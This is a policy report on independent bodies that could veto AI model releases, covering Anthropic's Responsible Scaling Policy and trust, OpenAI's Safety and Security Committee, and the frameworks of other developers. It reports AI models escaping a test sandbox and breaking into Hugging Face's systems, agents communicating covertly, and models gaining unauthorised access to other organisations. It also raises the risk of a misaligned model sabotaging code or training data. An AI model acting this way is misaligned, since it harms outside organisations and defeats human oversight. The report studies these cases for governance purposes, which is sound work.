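# Independent bodies with exclusive authority over AI release decisions: legitimacy and constraints

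## What a release decision is and what exclusive authority over it means

A release decision is a developer's decision to make an AI model available to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff for wide use. Executives usually make this decision under the authority of the company's board of directors. One proposed reform would give it to an independent safety board, a body outside the management chain that could refuse a launch without being overruled by anyone in the company. The proposal responds to a conflict of interest. The executives who judge whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for revenue and competitive position, while people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a bad launch. The opposing worry is that a handful of unelected experts would control a technology of great public value without bearing the consequences of their mistakes.

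In this report, the company board is the ordinary board of directors, and the safety board is the proposed independent body.

### The stages of release

Few models go from secret to public in one step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's machines, available through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API, which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. A developer chooses a level and can later move to another.

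OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 shows how many choices one release can involve. In August, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's own account of Astra's development. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow within days, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.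 Later that month, the company decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of its instructions and on reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Developers usually start with internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without releasing it publicly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how developers make this decision than about how they decide on public launches. The standard for internal deployment may also be lower. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety head said that development should be safe inside the company too, but used the phrase "extremely high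 bar" only for models shipped to users (Business Today, *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*, 2026).

A safety board's powers over internal deployment depend on how the term is defined. Most of the literature limits it to systems that the developer keeps for its exclusive use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy access to the same model. Under the usual definition, a board with a say over internal deployment would lose it when the model launched publicly, even though the model might then be taking on its most sensitive work inside the company. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous in legal texts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix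 and colleagues, 2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the word could cover more than public or commercial release.

A company can switch off an internal model at once, but it may not be able to undo what the model has done. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used for research could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors.

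Limited access is the easiest stage to reverse. While a model runs on the developer's servers for a few selected customers, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. Public access to a hosted model is also reversible, but reversing it is more disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Later in June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic's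 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Withdrawal is therefore also a release decision, and a company can reverse it too. Withdrawal ends further use of the model but does not retrieve the code, text or attack methods that users have already obtained.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, is irreversible. Anyone can copy the files, run them privately and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, since people who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors. That cost limits who can use the model, but the developer still cannot recall it. Some developers therefore offer a model through an API first and publish the weights only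 after a period of observation.

When a safety board would need to act depends on whether a release can be reversed. A board with the power to order withdrawal can repair some of the damage from mistakenly approving a hosted model, but for published weights, only a refusal beforehand has any effect. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that votes only once, just before a public launch, takes all of those earlier decisions as given.

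### Who holds the decision by default

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the company board. By default, the board has legal authority over the company's business, as set out in Delaware's corporate statute, which governs many large American companies. The board appoints a chief executive and other senior managers to run the company, and normally leaves model launches to them. It keeps its authority when it delegates, so it can still decide on a particular launch itself, attach conditions to it or replace the executives.

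Directors have the legal power to stop a launch, but in practice they may be poorly placed to use it. Many work part-time and rely on management for information, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) observe in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They may therefore learn of a launch's risks only from people who want it to go ahead.

Some AI developers have added to this basic structure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That duty makes it easier for directors to justify rejecting a profitable but dangerous launch, but the decision is still theirs. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company, usually through the right to choose its directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require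 a halt to a release. That committee is the closest existing equivalent to a safety board.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what must be in place before training or release continues. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Meta's 2025 framework, in which crossing a risk threshold leads to an outcome such as "do not release", with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, in which it triggers required safeguards. Both kinds of framework set a standard for the release decision but leave open who judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

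### Four levels of power over one launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 June. Tests show that it finds and exploits software flaws better than anything on the market, and that its safeguards stop most but not all attempts at misuse. A rival plans to launch the same week, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. The safety board thinks the safeguards need two more months of work.

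If the safety board can only advise, it writes to the chief executive recommending a delay, and management can still launch on 1 June. The members can then publish their advice or resign, and employees or shareholders may support them. Schuett and colleagues say these possibilities give a company a real incentive to listen, but their own examples show that they may achieve little. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board.

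Suppose the safety board asks for a 60-day delay. If the company's rules treat this as only a request, management can decline it, and the board gains little beyond a record of the request and the refusal. If the rules oblige management to grant a fixed pause, the launch moves to 31 July. Management can use that time to improve the safeguards, or it can leave them unchanged and then launch over the same objection. A fixed pause is useful when tests are unfinished and the results might change minds. It is much less useful when both sides have seen the evidence and disagree about how much risk to accept.

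With an approval right, or veto, the safety board can block the launch on 1 June and on every later date until it consents, but it cannot order a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an ancient precedent in the tribunes of Rome, who could stop public business but not run it. Management can still strengthen the safeguards and apply again, offer a weaker version, or drop the product. If the approval right covers only public access, management can also sell the model to a few large customers or keep using it internally, so it is important how the drafters list the stages that need approval.

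Management may also be able to get around the veto itself. An override is a procedure that lets another person or body lawfully set aside the safety board's decision. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets the company board override a decision if it reaches the same voting majority as the body it overrules. They add that senior management or the directors can simply disband a body that sits inside the company. An external body with a contract is better protected from being disbanded, but the worst legal consequence the paper foresees for a company that ignores its decision is liability for breach of contract. A developer that expected large enough profits from a 1 June launch might therefore ignore the decision and pay damages.

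Exclusive authority means that neither the chief executive nor the company board can override the safety board's refusal, and no other committee can approve the launch in the safety board's place. Management would still decide what to train and when to propose a launch. Unless the rules provide otherwise, it would also choose which tests to run and which results to pass on, so the safety board could reach the wrong answer because it saw only part of the evidence. The safety board's authority is also exclusive only within the company. A government order took Fable 5 offline, and a safety board's approval would not have kept the model running.

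### The weak and strong forms

In its weak form, exclusive authority means that the company cannot release a model without the safety board's consent, and no one can override the board's refusal. In the example, the model stays off the market until the board agrees, and it stays off permanently if management loses interest in the meantime. A launch therefore requires the agreement of both management and the board.

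The strong form would also let the safety board order a release that management opposes. Suppose the two months have passed and the safeguards now work. The safety board wants hospitals and power companies to have the model so they can find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Management would rather keep it for internal research, where it gives the company a lead over rivals. Under the weak form, management wins this dispute. That is the best argument for the strong form, because reserving a highly capable model for insiders has its own dangers. Charnock and colleagues list the concentration of power within AI companies among the concerns about internal deployment.

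However, a launch takes staff, computing capacity and money, and it exposes the company to legal claims. A body that could command all of this would be running part of the business, and members chosen for their judgement of danger may have no skill at that. The safety board can also correct a mistaken refusal by approving the model later, although the delay means some benefits are lost, whereas nobody can correct a mistaken order to publish weights. The weak form is more workable, and existing proposals are closer to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for instance, want a person who does not report to the chief executive to have the power to stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and AI agents that operate outside a closed test environment. Their plan includes no power to order a release. It also allows overrides, provided that the company publishes who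 can use them and records each use, so it falls short of exclusive authority even in the weak form.

No large AI developer is known to have adopted either form. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found none that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Among the corporate ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram.

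## Who decides on release at the main AI developers

Anthropic follows the usual pattern of leaving launches to management. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, except that the company board and an outside trust must both agree if the case for release depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published much less about who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides unless the Safety and Security Committee requires a halt, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

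### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it offers to the public, as well as internal models whose risks go well beyond those already reported. It describes the models' capabilities and safeguards and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

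Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weaknesses in the methods and evidence, and the company usually also consults trusted outsiders. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects most of the directors.

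The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and makes judgement calls in interpreting it. The officer's approval is the nearest thing to a safety veto within Anthropic's management. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the officer is an employee, whom a company can ordinarily replace.

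Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each launch, but when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For internal deployment, the analysis can come later. If the company determines that a model already in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report, which may come after months of internal use, must also explain how the company decided to deploy such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

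Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public adds some detail about individual launches. As Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, a unit called the Frontier Red Team analyses before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A safety and risk committee of the company board helps to oversee model safety. Its members at the time were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

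Neither account gives the committee a vote on launches. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the company board on a powerful but dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer on this than the prospectus and leaves ordinary release decisions with management.

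### When the company board and the trust must agree

Suppose tests show that a new Anthropic model could help people build weapons, and that its safeguards sometimes fail. If management argues that the remaining risk is low in absolute terms, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the Risk Report themselves. Management could instead accept that the risk is high but argue that releasing the model adds little to it, because rivals already offer equally dangerous models. If this argument, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the company board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

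It makes sense to single out this argument because any developer can make it about any other. The whole industry could therefore become less careful while each company truthfully claimed to be adding little risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. Requiring consent from people who do not run the business is a check on the temptation to use the argument.

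In these cases approval requires the LTBT's consent, but management has considerable influence over whether a case qualifies. The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Under Anthropic's rules on outside review, by contrast, a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the company board or the LTBT judges that it is. A similar rule for marginal risk would let the LTBT decide for itself that its consent is required.

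The approval also applies to the Risk Report, not to a particular launch. The policy sets out no equivalent step for the analysis of a model that Anthropic releases between reports. The company board can change the policy if the chief executive and the officer propose it. The board must consult the LTBT but does not need the trust's consent, even to remove the trust's approval right. The trust's protection against such a change is its power to replace most of the directors.

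Until February 2026, the policy limited the decision-makers more tightly. Earlier versions listed the safeguards required at each capability level and implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. In the new policy, it also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

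Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, largely accept this reasoning. They note that the old commitment already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Even so, they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The change also makes it more important who decides, because people weighing benefits and drawbacks have discretion that a rule requiring a pause would deny them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required the company board to approve deploying any model above a certain capability level, with relatively little downside. Version 3.4 contains no such requirement.

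Anthropic still has some duties to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. It must delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts as needed until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. It also says it may pause in other circumstances, which leaves that choice to Anthropic.

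### The trust's powers over outside review

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT more ways to question management's conclusions. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The review can be public or private and cover all or part of the report.

The reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They are free to criticise the company, including its main claims and its decisions about what to withhold from the public, but confidentiality rules limit what they can disclose.

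A review gives the trustees information from outside management, which part-time overseers often lack. It does not stop a launch, because the policy does not require the company to wait for the reviewers or follow their recommendations. Anthropic says only that it will try to move towards completing reviews before the company board and the trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. For now, a critical review would mainly help the trustees decide whether to withhold consent in a marginal-risk case or put pressure on the directors.

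### The trust, the founders and the public shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 to help its directors balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the LTBT is designed to have five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and who have no financial interest in the company.

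The trust's main power comes from its Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Sharma notes that one of these seats has additional approval requirements. Class T is one of five share classes in the filing of 26 October 2026. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

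Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together they would have only 49.9% of the vote on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The two remaining classes, for employees and business partners, carry few or no voting rights. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a board that would force a launch. But the founders, including the chief executive and the president, keep decisive influence over three board seats.

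The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and so exempts it from some requirements on independent committees. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance.

Outside shareholders would also find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. To sue, they must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of votes, which excludes the founders' special share, for a year. The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement in their own right. Sharma points out that if all of them ignored a breach, an ordinary investor could not enforce the agreement directly.

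### Why electing directors differs from deciding a release

Suppose management plans to launch a model on 1 June and the trustees believe it is unsafe. If management's case does not rest on marginal risk, the launch does not need the trustees' consent. They can request an outside review, but management does not have to wait for it. They can also call for intervention from the directors they elected, and can replace those directors if they decline. The new directors would have to learn the facts, hold a vote and order management to stop, and the model could be on the market well before they finished.

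The new directors might also disagree with the trustees. Directors must balance shareholders' interests with the company's public purpose, whoever elected them, so they cannot simply vote as the trustees wish. A director could share the trustees' general concern about safety and still conclude that this launch is justified.

In other respects, the power to elect directors is greater than a veto. A safety board with a veto can stop a launch, but it leaves the same chief executive in charge of the next one. A company board elected by the trust can change the policy, set conditions for every future launch or dismiss the chief executive. Managers who expect the board to use these powers may drop a plan before anyone formally objects. The trust itself cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes, so its influence depends on whether the directors are willing to act.

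There is some reason to doubt that they would be. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. He gave that assurance three years before the public listing, and it does not bind today's directors. But investors wanted to hear that the board would not suddenly remove a chief executive, and the trust's influence over a disputed launch depends on the board being able to remove one.

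### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of the other four companies' published frameworks includes a body comparable to the LTBT. Stelling and colleagues examined versions of twelve developers' frameworks from before February 2026. Later revisions may have changed the details below.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board has ultimate authority over it. Under DeepMind's framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework, but it doesn't name them or make clear whether they advise or oversee. Outside input on safeguards is optional and advisory. The framework lists the capabilities the company tracks but doesn't identify the person or committee that would refuse a launch.

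Microsoft's framework gives designated senior executives authority over risk decisions and places the process within the company's wider corporate governance, including independent internal audit. The company also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework does not clearly define that person's responsibilities. The people who judge the risk are identifiable, but they are part of management. An internal audit could check whether they followed the procedure, but might not test whether they accepted too much risk.

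Meta's framework sets relatively clear criteria for going ahead, including "do not release" thresholds, and refers to a specific leadership team. Setting the thresholds in advance may restrain management, but management also applies them. The framework describes no internal audit and no standing body that can challenge management. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who overruled him on a launch could lose their seats.

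xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the least definite rules of the four. Stelling and colleagues found its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead vague, and found no structured system for reporting risks to senior management or the company board. When it revised its framework in August 2025, xAI changed many commitments from what it "would" do to what it "may" do. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. In July 2025 it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. With so much left to discretion, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular launch broke the company's rules.

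### How the frameworks scored on governance

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

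The governance criteria cover who is responsible for managing a risk, how the company decides to proceed, and its arrangements for challenge, audit and reporting. They also cover oversight by the board or another body, the company's risk culture, and how much it tells the public. Anthropic scored highest, with 49%, followed by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, with 38%, and OpenAI, with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median for the twelve companies was 20%.

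A company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 75%. The gap between that figure and the median was larger for governance than for any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not yet exist. If so, companies lack stronger checks on release mainly because they have not adopted practices that already exist.

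G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee at management level, which earned it 90% on that criterion. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel, who receive the results of capability tests at least every six months. All four hold management posts in the company, so this is not a safety board in the sense used here. SaferAI, which produced the study, disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework.

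The South Korean internet company Naver came closer to taking release decisions away from management. Its framework gives the final decision to the board or the board's risk management committee. For this it scored 90% on board oversight, the same as OpenAI, but it scored only 18% on governance because it published little about its other arrangements. The overall score therefore does not show whether somebody independent can block a launch.

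The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Anthropic's 49% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, under which the LTBT received deployment decisions before the company went ahead. Version 3.4 requires only prompt notice after management has approved a Risk Report, but it adds the approval right in marginal-risk cases and the powers over outside review. The old score is therefore a poor guide to the current policy.

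### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow these processes. The law does not require the developer to give anyone a veto, so a company can comply by describing a process in which the chief executive decides alone.

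Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If the LTBT's approval right appears only in the voluntary policy, the company might not face a fine for ignoring it.

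The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that explains how they allocate responsibility for these risks internally, and whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed with a model. The AI Office can therefore learn more than the public, for whom the Code requires at most a summary. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

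The table shows who holds each power over an ordinary launch. The entries for Anthropic are based on version 3.4 of its policy and the October 2026 filing, and the others are based on the earlier frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. At every company, the board's power to overrule management comes from general corporate law.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block | Who can overrule management |
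|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal risk specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company board or LTBT, in marginal-risk cases only | Company board, with four of seven directors elected by the LTBT |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody identified | Alphabet's company board |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Designated senior executives | Nobody identified | Company board |
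| Meta | Not specified | A leadership team | Nobody identified | Company board, with Zuckerberg controlling most shareholder votes |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody identified | Company board |

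## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the closest existing case

OpenAI has come closer to having a safety board than any company in the table above. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee will keep its power to halt releases. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested two delays and that nobody objected. But there is no known case of the SSC blocking a launch that management was determined to make.

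### From test results to the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research. Its Preparedness team assesses whether a model has these capabilities. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that it had also worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo.

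The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI staff. The framework makes this group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The group advises the chief executive or a delegate, and the SSC oversees the process from outside management.

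The SSC therefore depends largely on evidence gathered by employees of the company it oversees. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If OpenAI did weaken the team, the SSC would keep its formal powers but have less information for its decisions.

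The rules for the earlier steps are also less secure than they look. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain points out that this newer document is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It applies mainly to models released outside the company and does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the newer document, so it might be able to bypass the advisory group without being fined. The SSC's power to halt a release is based separately on OpenAI's agreements with the two states.

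### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, the year after its board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman was a member at first but stepped down later in 2024, which observers saw as making the committee more independent (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not made public.

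Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) recounts that the nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science, with no explicit role in AI safety. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the plan, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California and both states supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

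Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, when both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the SSC as a "critical decision maker" that must stay with the nonprofit.

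Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect was to make those powers harder to remove quietly, because OpenAI must now give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

### What the agreements say

The California agreement, a memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), requires a contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but the agreement does not describe that practice. If the company only had to notify the committee and allow it to object, a launch could go ahead when members did not respond in time, whereas a true approval right would block the launch until they approved it. The contract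 would show which arrangement applies, but it is not public.

The agreement also confirms that the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, a new chatbot might stay below every capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework because it is no better than its predecessors at helping people build weapons or attack computers. The SSC could still stop its release if it tended to encourage delusions in vulnerable users. Kolter has said that the committee considers effects on mental health as well as catastrophic risks. This discretion covers dangers that OpenAI did not foresee when it wrote the framework, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to say when the committee should have acted.

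The agreement does not let the SSC order a launch, so the committee's power resembles the weak form of exclusive authority. However, that power may not be exclusive. The agreement requires notice of a change to the committee's authority but not the attorney general's consent, so the nonprofit's board could try to narrow the SSC's powers. Most of that board's members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Corporate law determines how far a contract can prevent such a change.

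The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but can attend its meetings as an observer. The chair also receives the information that the board's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given on safety and security. This makes it harder for management to brief the company board on a risk while keeping the committee uninformed, but it does not help if management tells neither. The agreement leaves the other SSC members free to serve on both boards.

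Finally, the directors of OpenAI Group must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and the same rule applies to the SSC's decisions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. Suppose that delaying a launch by two months would cost $2 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh this loss to shareholders against the danger to the public, but OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to consider the loss when they decide a safety or security issue.

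The rule excludes shareholders' profits from the decision, but it does not always favour caution. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed could support a risky release as serving the mission. Directors could also argue that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, which would bring competition back into the decision.

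The wording of the mission adds to this difficulty. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune (2026) that the missions of the nonprofit and the company do not explicitly mention safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. That may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and one of those principles is long-term safety. But Not For Private Gain notes that the company's certificate of incorporation does not contain the Charter's commitments, which makes them harder to enforce.

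### The delays in Kolter's testimony

When O'Brien asked in late 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

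This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than advise. The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones. If the company holds back a launch until the committee has its answers, it is treating the review as a required step, which looks more like a right to approve launches than a right to object afterwards.

The testimony does not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. A week's wait for missing test results would do the company little harm, and management might have chosen to wait anyway. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, both in court and in his interview with O'Brien, whereas the agreement allows the committee to require them. The difference would matter only if the company refused a request.

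### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A veto over public launches could not have prevented this, because no release was involved. But the SSC's remit also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which should include decisions about testing.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain, staff noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other, but staff did not understand the significance. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed cyber testing three days later. It was not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning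 on these tests, and it took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee needs a rule requiring staff to report such incidents to it directly. Kolter's access to board papers would not have helped if the warnings never reached the board. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the problem was its judgement, which better reporting would not fix.

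Not For Private Gain considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and questions whether OpenAI was putting its mission first. It acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Similar failures at companies without an SSC suggest that the committee's oversight did not cause OpenAI's, and that having such a committee is not enough to prevent them.

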